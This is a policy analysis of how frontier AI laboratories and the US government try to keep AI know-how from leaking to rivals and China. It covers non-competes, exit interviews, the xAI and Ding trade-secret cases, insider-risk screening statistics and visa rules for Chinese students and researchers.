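The evidence on new firms is more mixed. *Screening Spinouts?* (Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara, 2018) found that where states enforced non-competes more strictly, fewer people left to start a company in the same industry, but the companies they did start were larger and more likely to survive. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission when it adopted its ban, predicted that the ban would lead to more than 8,500 extra start-ups a year, a forecast the National Law Review repeats. That forecast covers the whole economy, and it remains untested because the ban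 never took effect. In frontier AI, if OpenAI could have held Anthropic's founders to a one-year non-compete, they would have had to wait a year to start the company or move to a different line of work.

Employers argue that they would spend less on training and research if staff could take the results with them when they left. *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jeffers, 2024) gives this some support. When states enforced noncompete clauses more strictly, established companies that relied on skilled staff invested more, although fewer people founded new companies. The British government is also concerned that employers would spend less on training, according to Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform*.

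This argument looks weak at the frontier, because Californian laboratories spend billions of dollars on research even though they cannot use non-competes. They lose staff to one another but also recruit from one another. A laboratory that keeps a departing researcher from joining a rival for six months may gain from the delay, but the researcher sits idle and the rival repeats experiments that have already been done. Everyone else probably loses overall, unless expecting to keep secrets for longer leads laboratories to attempt research they would otherwise skip.

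### Exit interviews

An exit interview costs little and produces evidence, though it cannot stop anyone from leaving with a secret. The employer collects its devices, asks about personal accounts and reminds the researcher of what they agreed to. It then asks them to sign a certificate that they have returned or deleted all confidential material.

Before an exit interview, the interviewer should check recent upload logs, because a dishonest leaver will sign the exit paperwork anyway. It also helps to name the projects that remain confidential, since an honest person can't tell from "everything you learned here" where their skill ends and a secret begins. A detailed written list of the secrets would be a bad idea because the list itself would be worth stealing.

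The new employer can protect itself at the same time by telling recruits in writing to bring no files.

### xAI v. Li

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and nearly all of them went to OpenAI. On 28 August, xAI sued one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, who had accepted an offer from OpenAI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Li of breaking his confidentiality agreement and exit certificate, misappropriating trade secrets, illegally accessing data, and fraud.

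Li allegedly uploaded xAI's entire code base to a personal cloud account. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI said he resigned three days after selling about $7 million of xAI shares and later admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present. Li denies wrongdoing.

Within a week, xAI had won stronger protection than most non-competes would give. In *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Li to surrender his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that experts could find and remove xAI's files. He could not work on generative AI for any competitor, or discuss the subject with a competitor's staff, until xAI confirmed that the files were gone. A California court could impose these limits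 because xAI had evidence of copied files. OpenAI withdrew its offer, and Li never worked there.

The FBI had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and he learned that he was the subject of a criminal investigation. Stealing trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison per count, and theft for a foreign state is a separate crime. Judge Lin ruled that Li had to give evidence in the civil case but could refuse to answer individual questions to avoid incriminating himself. xAI was still suing Li in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

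### xAI v. OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI itself on 24 September 2025, alleging that it had hired the eight to get at xAI's secrets. The accusations against them varied a great deal, as Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) describes. Besides Li, xAI accused the engineer Jimmy Fraiture of copying files to his own device. OpenAI said that he had deleted them before he joined. Among the other six, two had kept work chats on personal devices, and one had tried and failed to open an internal xAI document after starting at OpenAI. Two more had simply changed jobs, with no claim that they took anything.

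Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 but let xAI try again. She accepted that xAI might have a case against a couple of its former employees. Two of them had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter around the time they copied files. But xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the copying or that anyone used the files at OpenAI. Lin reasoned that if a recruit's possession of files were enough, a company would risk liability whenever it hired someone who had improperly kept files from an old job.

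xAI's early success against Li had made this harder. As Tishler points out, the order that kept him out of OpenAI also meant that he could not have used anything there.

xAI asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused, and in March it filed a new complaint that centred on a presentation Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training, and wanted to know how xAI had built its Grok 4 model. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. She called discussing past work "a routine part of the hiring process", in a passage that MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes. Asking Li to do so did not suggest that OpenAI had induced him to reveal anything confidential.

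Because the case ended before the two sides had to exchange evidence, the ruling does not establish whether OpenAI learned anything from the presentation. It also does not protect every kind of interview. Apple claims that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to draw information out of candidates. If Apple can prove this, it would come much closer to encouragement than a general question about past work would.

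xAI has appealed. In August it argued that Lin had set "an impossibly high bar" and given bad actors a way to escape liability, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

### Proving that a rival used a secret

If the case had gone ahead, xAI would have had to show that its secrets had affected OpenAI's work. Tishler describes how WeRide, a self-driving car company, showed something similar about a rival in 2019 and won an injunction. The rival, founded by WeRide's former chief executive, had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another former employee's last day at WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time. The rival had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, where WeRide's code would need it to be.

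A sudden jump in ability is weaker evidence of copying in AI, because every frontier laboratory's models improve quickly. An identical bug might still reveal copied code, as it did in a design-software case that Tishler cites. But if a new team coded a remembered idea from scratch, its code would not carry over the original's bugs.

An employer that finds copied files should act within days against the person who has them and ask the new employer to preserve its records. Suing the new employer without evidence that it sought or used the files is much less promising. It can also be expensive, because federal law lets courts order a company that sues in bad faith to pay the other side's legal fees, though they rarely do.

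## Screening staff and restricting access inside a laboratory

Contracts and lawsuits mostly matter once someone has resigned or copied files. A laboratory has five main ways to act earlier to reduce insider risk, the chance that someone with authorised access takes or leaks protected information.

| Measure | What it protects against | Cost to research | Weakness against knowledge held in memory |
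|---|---|---|---|
| Background check before hiring | False CVs, hidden employers, past thefts | Slower hiring, and some good candidates give up | The person learns the secrets after joining |
| Continuing review | New outside jobs, undeclared travel, sudden money trouble | Staff may trust managers less and hide problems | Remembering a method leaves no trace |
| Access by need | One person taking everything | Teams cannot learn from one another's results | People who need a secret still remember it |
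| Logging access to sensitive files | Unnoticed copying | Analysts' time and false alarms | A log records who opened a file, but not what they remember |
| Support for staff under foreign pressure | Threats and blackmail | Fairly small | It helps only people who ask for it |

Giving staff access only to the information they need does the most to limit the secrets they can pass on from memory. Suppose a laboratory has 100 secret methods and five disloyal employees. If everyone can read everything, any one of the five could reveal all 100 methods. If the laboratory instead divides its methods and staff equally among ten closed projects, and assigns the five at random, together they will know about 41 methods on average (100 × (1 − 0.9⁵)). But each loyal researcher will also see only a tenth of the methods, and may repeat an experiment that already failed on another project.

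AI tools can undo these divisions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to the whole code base may reveal restricted work to anyone who asks the right question.

### What the security levels require

RAND's July 2026 report adapts five security levels from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues' (2024) study of how to protect model weights. Each level is meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before.

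| Level | Attacker | What the laboratory adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | One person with up to $10,000 and a few weeks | Ordinary good security and basic need-to-know rules |
| 3 | Ten professionals with $1 million, or an insider | Formal classification of secrets, an insider-risk programme, separate networks |
| 4 and 5 | A state agency with 100 to 1,000 people and $10 million to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, government-standard vetting, limits on remote work, travel and communication |

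The 20 experts RAND consulted considered the most serious threat to be human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and casual conversation. They thought even amateurs could learn secrets from former employees. These are opinions, not counts of actual leaks, and RAND does not rank the measures within each level. A laboratory therefore cannot use the report to decide whether to spend additional money on vetting or on logging.

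Laboratories' public commitments have concentrated on protecting model weights. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models. This limit works for weights because they are enormous files, but a valuable method can fit in a text message. Anthropic's standard at the time also did not cover sophisticated insiders working for a state. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guesses that most frontier laboratories are between levels 2 and 3 for weights, and that a few have begun on level 4. If so, most would struggle to stop an employee backed by a foreign intelligence service.

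### The Linwei Ding case

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. Google called him a junior employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024), but his job gave him access to confidential designs for the company's AI chips and the systems that connect them.

Google already used several of the measures above. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) describes how Google restricted these documents to staff who needed them for their work, logged transfers to outside accounts and limited the network access of employees visiting China. Its systems were also supposed to raise an alert when someone's badge and login were used in different places.

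In May 2022 Ding began copying text and screenshots from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop. He turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. According to The Wire China, a business magazine, a Google security employee explained at the trial that this stripped the labels that the monitoring software relied on. Ding transferred 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

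A Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer in June 2022. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for training large models on thousands of chips. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company. An intern scanned Ding's badge in California while he was in China raising money.

Google first noticed a later upload of 66 files. On 8 December 2023, an investigator questioned Ding, who was in China, by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted all confidential material, and closed the case. Ding resigned on 26 December, and within three days someone outside Google had told the company about his presentation to investors in Beijing. Investigators searched the logs only after this tip. They found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before and were already in the logs when Google accepted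 Ding's statement.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

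In August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions but upheld those for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The evidence that Ding was interested in working with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards, months after the uploads. By that September, in words quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

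On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

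### Files or know-how?

In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell the software team about Google's internal library, and asked whether that would break any confidentiality rules. Ding, who was still working for Google, replied that once a person had left a job, the rules covered documents but not knowledge.

A recruiter told him that the Chinese company Meituan thought he had too little experience with graphics chips. Another company worried that Google engineers might not adapt elsewhere because Google's systems were so self-contained, which is the problem of team-embedded knowledge. The files covered far more of Google's technology than one engineer would normally work on, so they could have filled gaps in his experience.

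The trial produced little evidence that the stolen documents spread Google's know-how. Prosecutors did not show that Ding sent them to anyone or opened them after uploading them, though he downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023. They said a video he made for a Chinese start-up programme showed Google's technology, and one of the programme's executives watched it. But a defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could reproduce Google's system from the 105 documents. Judge Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

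The Ding case therefore shows that an insider can take a large number of files, but not that a rival gained much from them. Because it concerned chips and data-centre software, it also provides little evidence of how methods for training models spread. The Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison* provides better evidence of stolen files being used. Peter Kisang Kim took trade secrets from the chipmaker Broadcom and consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up, so his employer had both the documents and someone who understood them.

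### Why most people flagged are innocent

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 staff, of whom five would pass secrets to a foreign state. It has a check that catches 90% of disloyal people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The chance that a flagged person is disloyal is

P = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of staff who are disloyal (0.0005), r is the share of them the check catches (0.9) and f is the share of innocent people it flags (0.05). The check flags about 500 innocent people and four or five disloyal ones, so P is about 0.9%.

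| Change to the example | Innocent people flagged | Disloyal people flagged | Share of flagged people who are disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 4.5 | 0.9% |
| The check wrongly flags only 1% | 100 | 4.5 | 4.3% |
| Ten times as many disloyal staff | 498 | 45 | 8.3% |
| An equally good, independent second check on everyone flagged | 25 | 4.1 | 14% |

A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely at someone, not to dismiss them. If each review takes 20 hours, 500 of them would still occupy about five people for a year. The review also has to use different evidence from the first check, because if both rely on trips abroad, they will flag the same innocent travellers.

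Automatic monitoring has the same problem on a larger scale. Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, or roughly two billion over the period when Ding made his main uploads. His 1,255 documents would have been about one in every 1.7 million of those events. A rule that flagged one event in 10,000 would have given Google's analysts 600 alerts a day.

### The dispute over nationality

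The security case for screening by nationality is that some people can be pressured by their home government whatever their own loyalties. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to assist state intelligence work. Officials can also threaten a researcher's parents or stop the researcher from leaving after a family visit. Since September, China has reportedly controlled the travel of some AI executives' relatives. A check on conduct may find nothing until the researcher gives in, and by then the secret may already have been passed on.

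The base rates weaken this argument, even on generous assumptions. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 staff are Chinese nationals and four of the five disloyal employees are among them. A Chinese national would then be 16 times as likely as a colleague to be disloyal, but 1,996 of the 2,000 would be innocent. If the laboratory applied its check only to this group, it would miss the fifth disloyal employee, and about 3.5% of those it flagged would be disloyal, compared with 0.9% if it checked everyone. Nationality would add some information, but nearly all the people flagged would still be innocent, and all of them would be Chinese nationals.

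Past cases show that such a rule could easily miss people. Klaus Fuchs, the Los Alamos spy, was a German-born British citizen. Chenguang Gong, who was sentenced to 46 months for stealing military sensor technology, holds both US and Chinese citizenship, according to the Justice Department, so a rule that covered only foreigners might not have applied to him. Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026) reports that Peter Williams, an executive at the defence company L3Harris, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets in a case that led to sanctions on people and companies, some of them in Russia and the United Arab Emirates. Screening aimed at China would have focused on the wrong country in his case.

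US law also generally forbids employers from selecting staff by national origin. There are exceptions for jobs that need a security clearance, and export rules can require a licence before some foreign nationals see controlled technology.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department began its China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage, but it also charged academics with hiding Chinese ties from universities or funding agencies. Several of these prosecutions failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022, and an appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction of the Kansas chemist Franklin Tao in 2024.

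MIT Technology Review's *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (2021) counted 148 people charged under the China Initiative, 130 of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter had been convicted, though others were awaiting trial or out of reach abroad. The Biden administration ended the initiative in February 2022.

For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, and many who think about leaving never go. But Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?* (2024) reports that departures increased by 75% after the China Initiative began, and that 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the US left between 2010 and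 2021. About two-thirds of those who left went to China.

The initiative was probably one of several causes. Chinese universities were offering better jobs, the pandemic disrupted careers, and the US had more Chinese scientists who could leave. In AI, Sheehan and Zhuang found no mass exodus. A company's security check is also far less frightening than a criminal charge.

Even so, a small increase in departures could do more harm than screening prevents. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, about one researcher in 60 moved to China each year. At that rate, a laboratory with 2,000 Chinese employees would lose about 33 of them a year. If hostile screening raised the rate by 75%, another 25 would go every year, each free to use their general skill at a Chinese laboratory. A spy with years of access could do more damage than any one of them, but there would be at most four such spies among the 2,000.

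The argument over nationality continued in the Ding case. In April 2025 Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reports.

### Screening by conduct and by access

A check on Ding's nationality in 2019 would have flagged him along with every other Chinese engineer at Google. A background check would probably have found nothing, because he began copying files three years after he joined. His later conduct gave Google much better reasons to investigate. He had two undeclared roles at other companies, spent five months in China in 2022–23, and later had someone scan his badge in California while he was abroad. The badge scan alone did not prove theft, since his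 intern testified that employees often scanned badges for colleagues after Google told staff to return to the office. But few innocent people would have shown all these signs and also converted hundreds of confidential notes into PDFs.

Screening staff by their conduct can keep false alarms low if it combines several specific signs and applies the same rules to everyone. It works best against copying, and may miss an employee who reads only what their job requires and later describes it to a friend.

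A laboratory can decide whom to screen by which secrets they need to know. If only 200 of the 10,000 staff need to know its most valuable methods, it can check those 200 thoroughly, whatever their nationality. The same 5% error rate would then flag ten innocent people instead of 500. If disloyal staff are no more likely than others to be in this group, there is only about a 10% chance that it includes any of the five disloyal employees. But a foreign state would try to get its people into the group, so a request to join needs closer scrutiny than an ordinary transfer. The arrangement also fails if the 200 discuss the methods freely with other colleagues, or if so many colleagues need exceptions that the group grows to 2,000.

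Supporting staff who are pressured to reveal secrets can protect what they remember as well as files, because it may stop them from talking. A researcher whose parents have been visited by officials needs someone to tell, but will probably stay silent if they could lose their job for reporting it. A laboratory can promise in advance to keep paying staff who report pressure, provide them with a lawyer and, if necessary, move them temporarily to less sensitive work. Helping 20 people a year at $100,000 each would cost $2 million, much less than a frontier laboratory spends on experiments. This support would not have stopped Ding, who told the FBI that he had taken the notes for his career.

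## Setting US visa rules for Chinese students and researchers

A laboratory can screen only the people who apply to it, but the US government decides before then who can come to study, and later who can stay to work. A Chinese researcher who makes a career in the United States usually goes through four stages, and the government can act at each.

| Stage | What it allows | How the government can restrict it |
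|---|---|---|
| F-1 student visa, or J-1 visa for exchange visitors such as visiting researchers | Entry, and a stay until the course or programme ends | Refuse, shorten or revoke the visa, or limit the stay |
| Optional Practical Training (OPT) | A year of work in the graduate's field, plus two more in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) | Charge a fee, shorten the period or end the programme |
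| H-1B visa, which an employer sponsors | Skilled work, normally for up to six years | Cap the numbers or charge a fee |
| Permanent residence (a "green card") | Work for any employer, with no time limit | Limit the number for each country |

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs much of this system. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) states that F visas are for students who have a home abroad and come temporarily and solely to study. Many still stay after graduating, usually starting with Optional Practical Training (OPT). *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours skilled immigration, reports that 54% of graduates on F-1 visas use OPT, as do 67% of those with doctorates.

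Work visas and green cards are harder to get. The law caps new H-1B visas each year, and the government chooses among applicants by lottery. Universities are exempt from the cap, and some senior researchers can instead use the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability. Citizens of any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of employment-based green cards in a year, so Chinese and Indian applicants often spend years on temporary visas while they wait.

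The stage at which a visa restriction applies strongly affects how much know-how spreads. A student who never gets a visa receives no training in the United States. A new PhD who cannot get permission to work leaves with an American education, and a researcher who has to leave after five years at a frontier laboratory also takes unwritten know-how.

### Measures from 2018 to 2025

In June 2018 the State Department began giving some Chinese graduate students in fields such as robotics, aviation and advanced manufacturing visas that lasted one year instead of five. Students could finish their courses after the visa expired, because it only governed entry, but they needed a new one to return from a summer at home or a conference abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long renewal delays that left students unsure whether they could graduate. They also describe talk in Washington of banning Chinese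 students altogether. ChinaFile's *How Should the U.S. Government Treat Chinese Students in America?* (2019) cites Chinese data suggesting that by 2019 the US was also refusing more students with Chinese government sponsorship.

President Trump signed Proclamation 10043 on 29 May 2020. It bars Chinese nationals from entering on F or J visas for graduate study or research if they are funded by, or have ever worked, studied or done research at, an organisation in China that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. Military-civil fusion is China's strategy of using civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces. The proclamation exempts undergraduates, permanent residents, spouses of Americans, and people in fields that officials decide would not help the Chinese military. It has no end date.

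The proclamation does not name any organisations, and the State Department has sole discretion over whom it covers. The Association of American Universities (AAU) and 40 other associations asked for a briefing after reports that officials were applying the proclamation very broadly and delaying students' careers.

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the US would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or studying in "critical fields". GBH (2025) noted that Rubio did not define these fields and that about 280,000 Chinese students were then in the country. Three months later President Trump surprised his own supporters by saying he would admit 600,000 Chinese students (AP, 2025). The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces visa revocations for Chinese students* lists the May policy as final and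 records no later order changing it.

It is unclear how many Chinese students lost their visas as a result. According to AAU's *Policy actions against international students*, the State Department said in January 2026 that it had revoked 8,000 student visas as part of a wider immigration crackdown. The total covers all nationalities and includes people who had overstayed or allegedly broken the law. Even if all 8,000 had been Chinese, they would have made up less than 3% of the Chinese students in the country.

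That September, the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025) imposed a $100,000 payment for new H-1B workers. According to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*, the immigration service later limited the fee to people outside the US. A laboratory could therefore hire a Chinese graduate of Stanford who was still in the US without paying the fee, but would have to pay it to hire a graduate living in Beijing or London. In December a federal court in Washington upheld the fee.

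### Changes in 2026

In June 2026 a court in Massachusetts ruled that the H-1B fee was an unlawful tax. Trump extended the fee for a year on 18 September, but another federal judge issued a preliminary injunction within two weeks, and DHS has suspended it while the case continues. AIP also describes a separate DHS proposal from August to charge $103,265 for every H-1B petition that counts towards the annual cap. This one would apply to graduates already in the US.

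Proclamation 10043 may also have become broader in June, without any change to its text, when the Defense Department published a new list of 188 Chinese military companies. The list includes Baidu and Alibaba, which is suing to be removed. In *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials*, Chodorow Law Offices expects visa officers to treat ties to these companies as grounds for refusal, because the list describes many of them as contributors to military-civil fusion. If the firm is right, an engineer who worked on Alibaba's Qwen models could be unable to start a doctorate in the United States. An American company could still hire the same engineer on an H-1B visa, which the proclamation does not cover.

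In July DHS tried to end "duration of status", which lets students stay until they finish their courses. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS publishes a rule to establish a fixed time-period of admission* describes the replacement, under which students would have to apply for an extension to stay beyond a fixed period. Graduate students would also need approval to transfer or change their educational objectives. The fixed period would be at most four years, which DHS considers enough for many undergraduate and master's students. Doctorates often take longer, and AIP reports that more than 90% of international doctoral students in physics and astronomy need over four years. DHS says eligible students should have no difficulty getting an extension, but the American Physical Society expects hundreds of thousands of applications a year to lengthen existing backlogs.

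China called the rule discriminatory and reserved the right to respond. A Chinese student who had been planning a computer science doctorate in the US said the rule left him with a dilemma (Chen, 2026, *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*). A federal court in Massachusetts postponed the rule on 14 September, the day before it was due to take effect.

In October the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging universities $70,000 for each student's first period of Optional Practical Training and $30,000 for each later one, so three years of work after a STEM degree would cost $100,000. A frontier laboratory that pays researchers $1 million a year could easily afford this fee, but a university is much less likely to pay it for a graduate who is leaving to work for someone else.

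| Measure | Nationalities | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 | Chinese | In force |
| Revocation policy of May 2025 | Chinese | No order withdrawing it, but Trump has since welcomed Chinese students |
| $100,000 H-1B fee | All | Suspended after an injunction |
| $103,265 H-1B fee | All | Proposed |
| Fixed stays for students | All | Postponed by a court |
| OPT fees | All | Proposed |

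The newer measures are mainly about jobs and fraud. *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who calls OPT a pipeline for cheap foreign labour. Senator Eric Schmitt made a similar complaint in a letter that led DHS to re-examine the programme, according to The PIE News. *What's the Problem with Optional Practical Training (OPT)?* (Jacobs, 2025) describes OPT as one of the country's largest guest-worker programmes, with no cap. These complaints have little to do with know-how reaching China, but the fees would affect where Chinese researchers work.

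Shen (2026), in *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, argues for the US Chamber of Commerce that DHS can charge only what it costs to process applications. DHS based its proposed fee on the H-1B fee instead. To justify the proposal, DHS cites more than 10,000 OPT participants with "highly suspect employers". The Institute for Progress replies that these are about 3% of participants and that DHS could simply bar suspect employers from the programme.

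### What has happened to student numbers

The Center for Immigration Studies, which wants less immigration, found that the State Department issued far fewer F-1 visas to Chinese and Indian nationals between May and August 2025, according to People's Daily Online's *Will fewer Chinese students make the US 'safer'?* (2026). This doesn't necessarily mean that more applicants were refused, because fewer people may have applied. The State Department also stopped scheduling student interviews for about three weeks that summer.

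The best enrolment figures come from Open Doors, the Institute of International Education's annual count, which found 1.1 million international students in 2025/26 (Childs, 2026, *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students*). The total fell by less than 3%, but it includes graduates on OPT, whose numbers rose by 14% as earlier, larger classes finished their degrees. Excluding these graduates, the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 calculates a fall of 8.3%.

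New enrolments fell much faster, by 17.7%, although eight countries sent record numbers of students (Nair, 2026, *11 charts that explain the latest US international student data*). A preliminary survey of 809 institutions then found another 15% fall in autumn 2026 (The Korea Times, 2026, *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%*). If those institutions are typical, new enrolments are now about 30% below their 2024/25 level. Graduate numbers fell by 13% and then 15%, or about 26% over two years (凤凰网). OPT participation has also begun to fall, and is down 6%.

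Universities blame visa and entry restrictions, rising costs and stronger recruitment by other countries. Students are also worried about cuts to research funding. Nobody has worked out how much each factor contributes. Of the institutions surveyed, 95% think students would probably look elsewhere if Optional Practical Training (OPT) ended.

The Chinese figures are even harder to attribute to recent policy. Open Doors counted 254,458 Chinese students in 2025/26, 4.3% fewer than the year before and almost a third below the 2019/20 peak. This was the sixth annual fall in a row, so the decline began during the pandemic. The number of Indian students fell faster, by 6.5%, although the US government had singled out China. Of the Chinese students, 23.3%, or about 59,000, study mathematics or computing, and most of them will never train a frontier model.

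### Evidence about AI researchers

Figures suggest that the US has more trouble attracting Chinese AI researchers than keeping them. In MacroPolo's 2019 sample, 56% of Chinese-trained authors worked or studied at US institutions, and 87% of those stayed. But the share of Chinese-trained authors who work in China has risen sharply since. Much of that rise came before the 2025 measures, and better jobs in China could explain it as well as visa rules could.

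American companies have also come to rely more on foreign-born researchers. A census study by Akcigit and colleagues, summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute, found that the US-born share of AI researchers in industry fell by 5.5 percentage points, while the share from China rose by 3.8 points and the share from India by 2.0.

There is no comparable study of what happens when an AI laboratory cannot get a visa for someone it wants to hire. Economists have studied H-1B limits for employers in general, with mixed results. Britta Glennon found that multinational companies short of H-1B visas hired more people abroad, particularly in Canada, India and China. Doran, Gelber and Isen compared firms that won and lost H-1B lotteries in the 2000s and found that the winners hired fewer other workers and did not patent significantly more. Kato and Sparber found that a tighter H-1B cap discouraged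 the most able foreign students from applying to American universities. A frontier laboratory that loses a specialist in large training runs is likely to be hurt more than the average firm in the lotteries, because many of those firms wanted ordinary programmers.

### The argument over admission

Some politicians want to keep nearly all Chinese students out of the US. In March 2025, House Republicans introduced the Stop CCP VISAs Act, which would end student visas for Chinese nationals, according to Fox News. The Center for Immigration Studies has not called for ending these visas, but it presents the drop in visas as good for American students and national security.

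The best argument for a broad restriction is that no other measure can stop people from using their general skills in China. A researcher can learn in California how to judge experiments, then go home and use that judgment at a Chinese laboratory without breaking any law. Visa officers cannot tell which 22-year-old applicants will do this. In the Hoover Institution study, most of the 80 DeepSeek authors with American experience are now in China.

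The study leaves out people who stayed in America, though. Many of DeepSeek's authors had never worked abroad, so refusing visas would not have stopped the company from hiring them. The Asian Law Caucus' *Trump's New Assault on Chinese Students and Scholars Betrays Americans' Core Values* argues that such policies punish people for their nationality rather than their actions, and compares them with the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882.

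Under Proclamation 10043, the US takes a narrower approach and screens people by institution and field. A graduate of a military research institute is more likely than other applicants to take what they learn back to the Chinese armed forces, and the US can refuse that person while admitting most others. This argument is reasonable when the institution really does military work and the applicant was involved in it.

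Screening by employer works less well for AI. Alibaba is on the Defense Department's list because of its affiliation with a Chinese ministry, but a former employee may have worked on online shopping. Screening by field is no easier, because the same training methods can produce a chatbot or a military system. Screening can also keep know-how out of the US. Someone who has trained models at Alibaba knows things that American researchers may not, including which methods failed.

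Supporters of admitting Chinese students and researchers want them to stay once they arrive. Sheehan and Zhuang recommend more certainty about visas and better conditions for building a career. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, recommended green cards for everyone who earns a STEM doctorate at an accredited American university. Permanent residents can change employers or start a company without asking the government, so they have fewer reasons to leave.

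The Institute for Progress estimates that the fees on Optional Practical Training (OPT) would shrink the highly skilled STEM workforce by 6.3% over ten years and cost about $362 billion a year in lost output. These figures depend on how many people the fees would drive away, which is very uncertain. In one model, OPT participation falls by between 23% and 99%.

Opponents can reply that a green card does not protect someone's parents in China from pressure, and that a few returnees may matter more than everyone who stays. Of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went back, one founded Moonshot. Whether the loss of those ten outweighs the benefit of keeping the other 87 depends on how much more a returnee contributes to China than the same person would have without going abroad.

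### A break-even calculation

Suppose the US admits 1,000 Chinese researchers. If they behave like those in the 2019 sample, 870 stay, 100 go to China and 30 go elsewhere. Now suppose the US refuses the same 1,000 people, and an assumed 800 of them work in China while the rest find places in countries such as Britain or Canada.

Let r be the value to China of one returnee, measured in home-trained researchers. Admission gives China 100r and refusal gives it 800, so admission helps China more only if r is greater than 8. In general, the threshold is

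r = h / q

where h is the share of refused researchers who work in China and q is the share of admitted researchers who go there.

| Admitted researchers who go to China | Refused researchers who work in China | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 80% | 13.3 |
| 10% | 80% | 8.0 |
| 17% | 80% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.0 |

The 10% in the sample has a statistical margin of 6% to 17%. If half of those admitted went to China, a returnee would need to be worth only 1.6 home-trained researchers.

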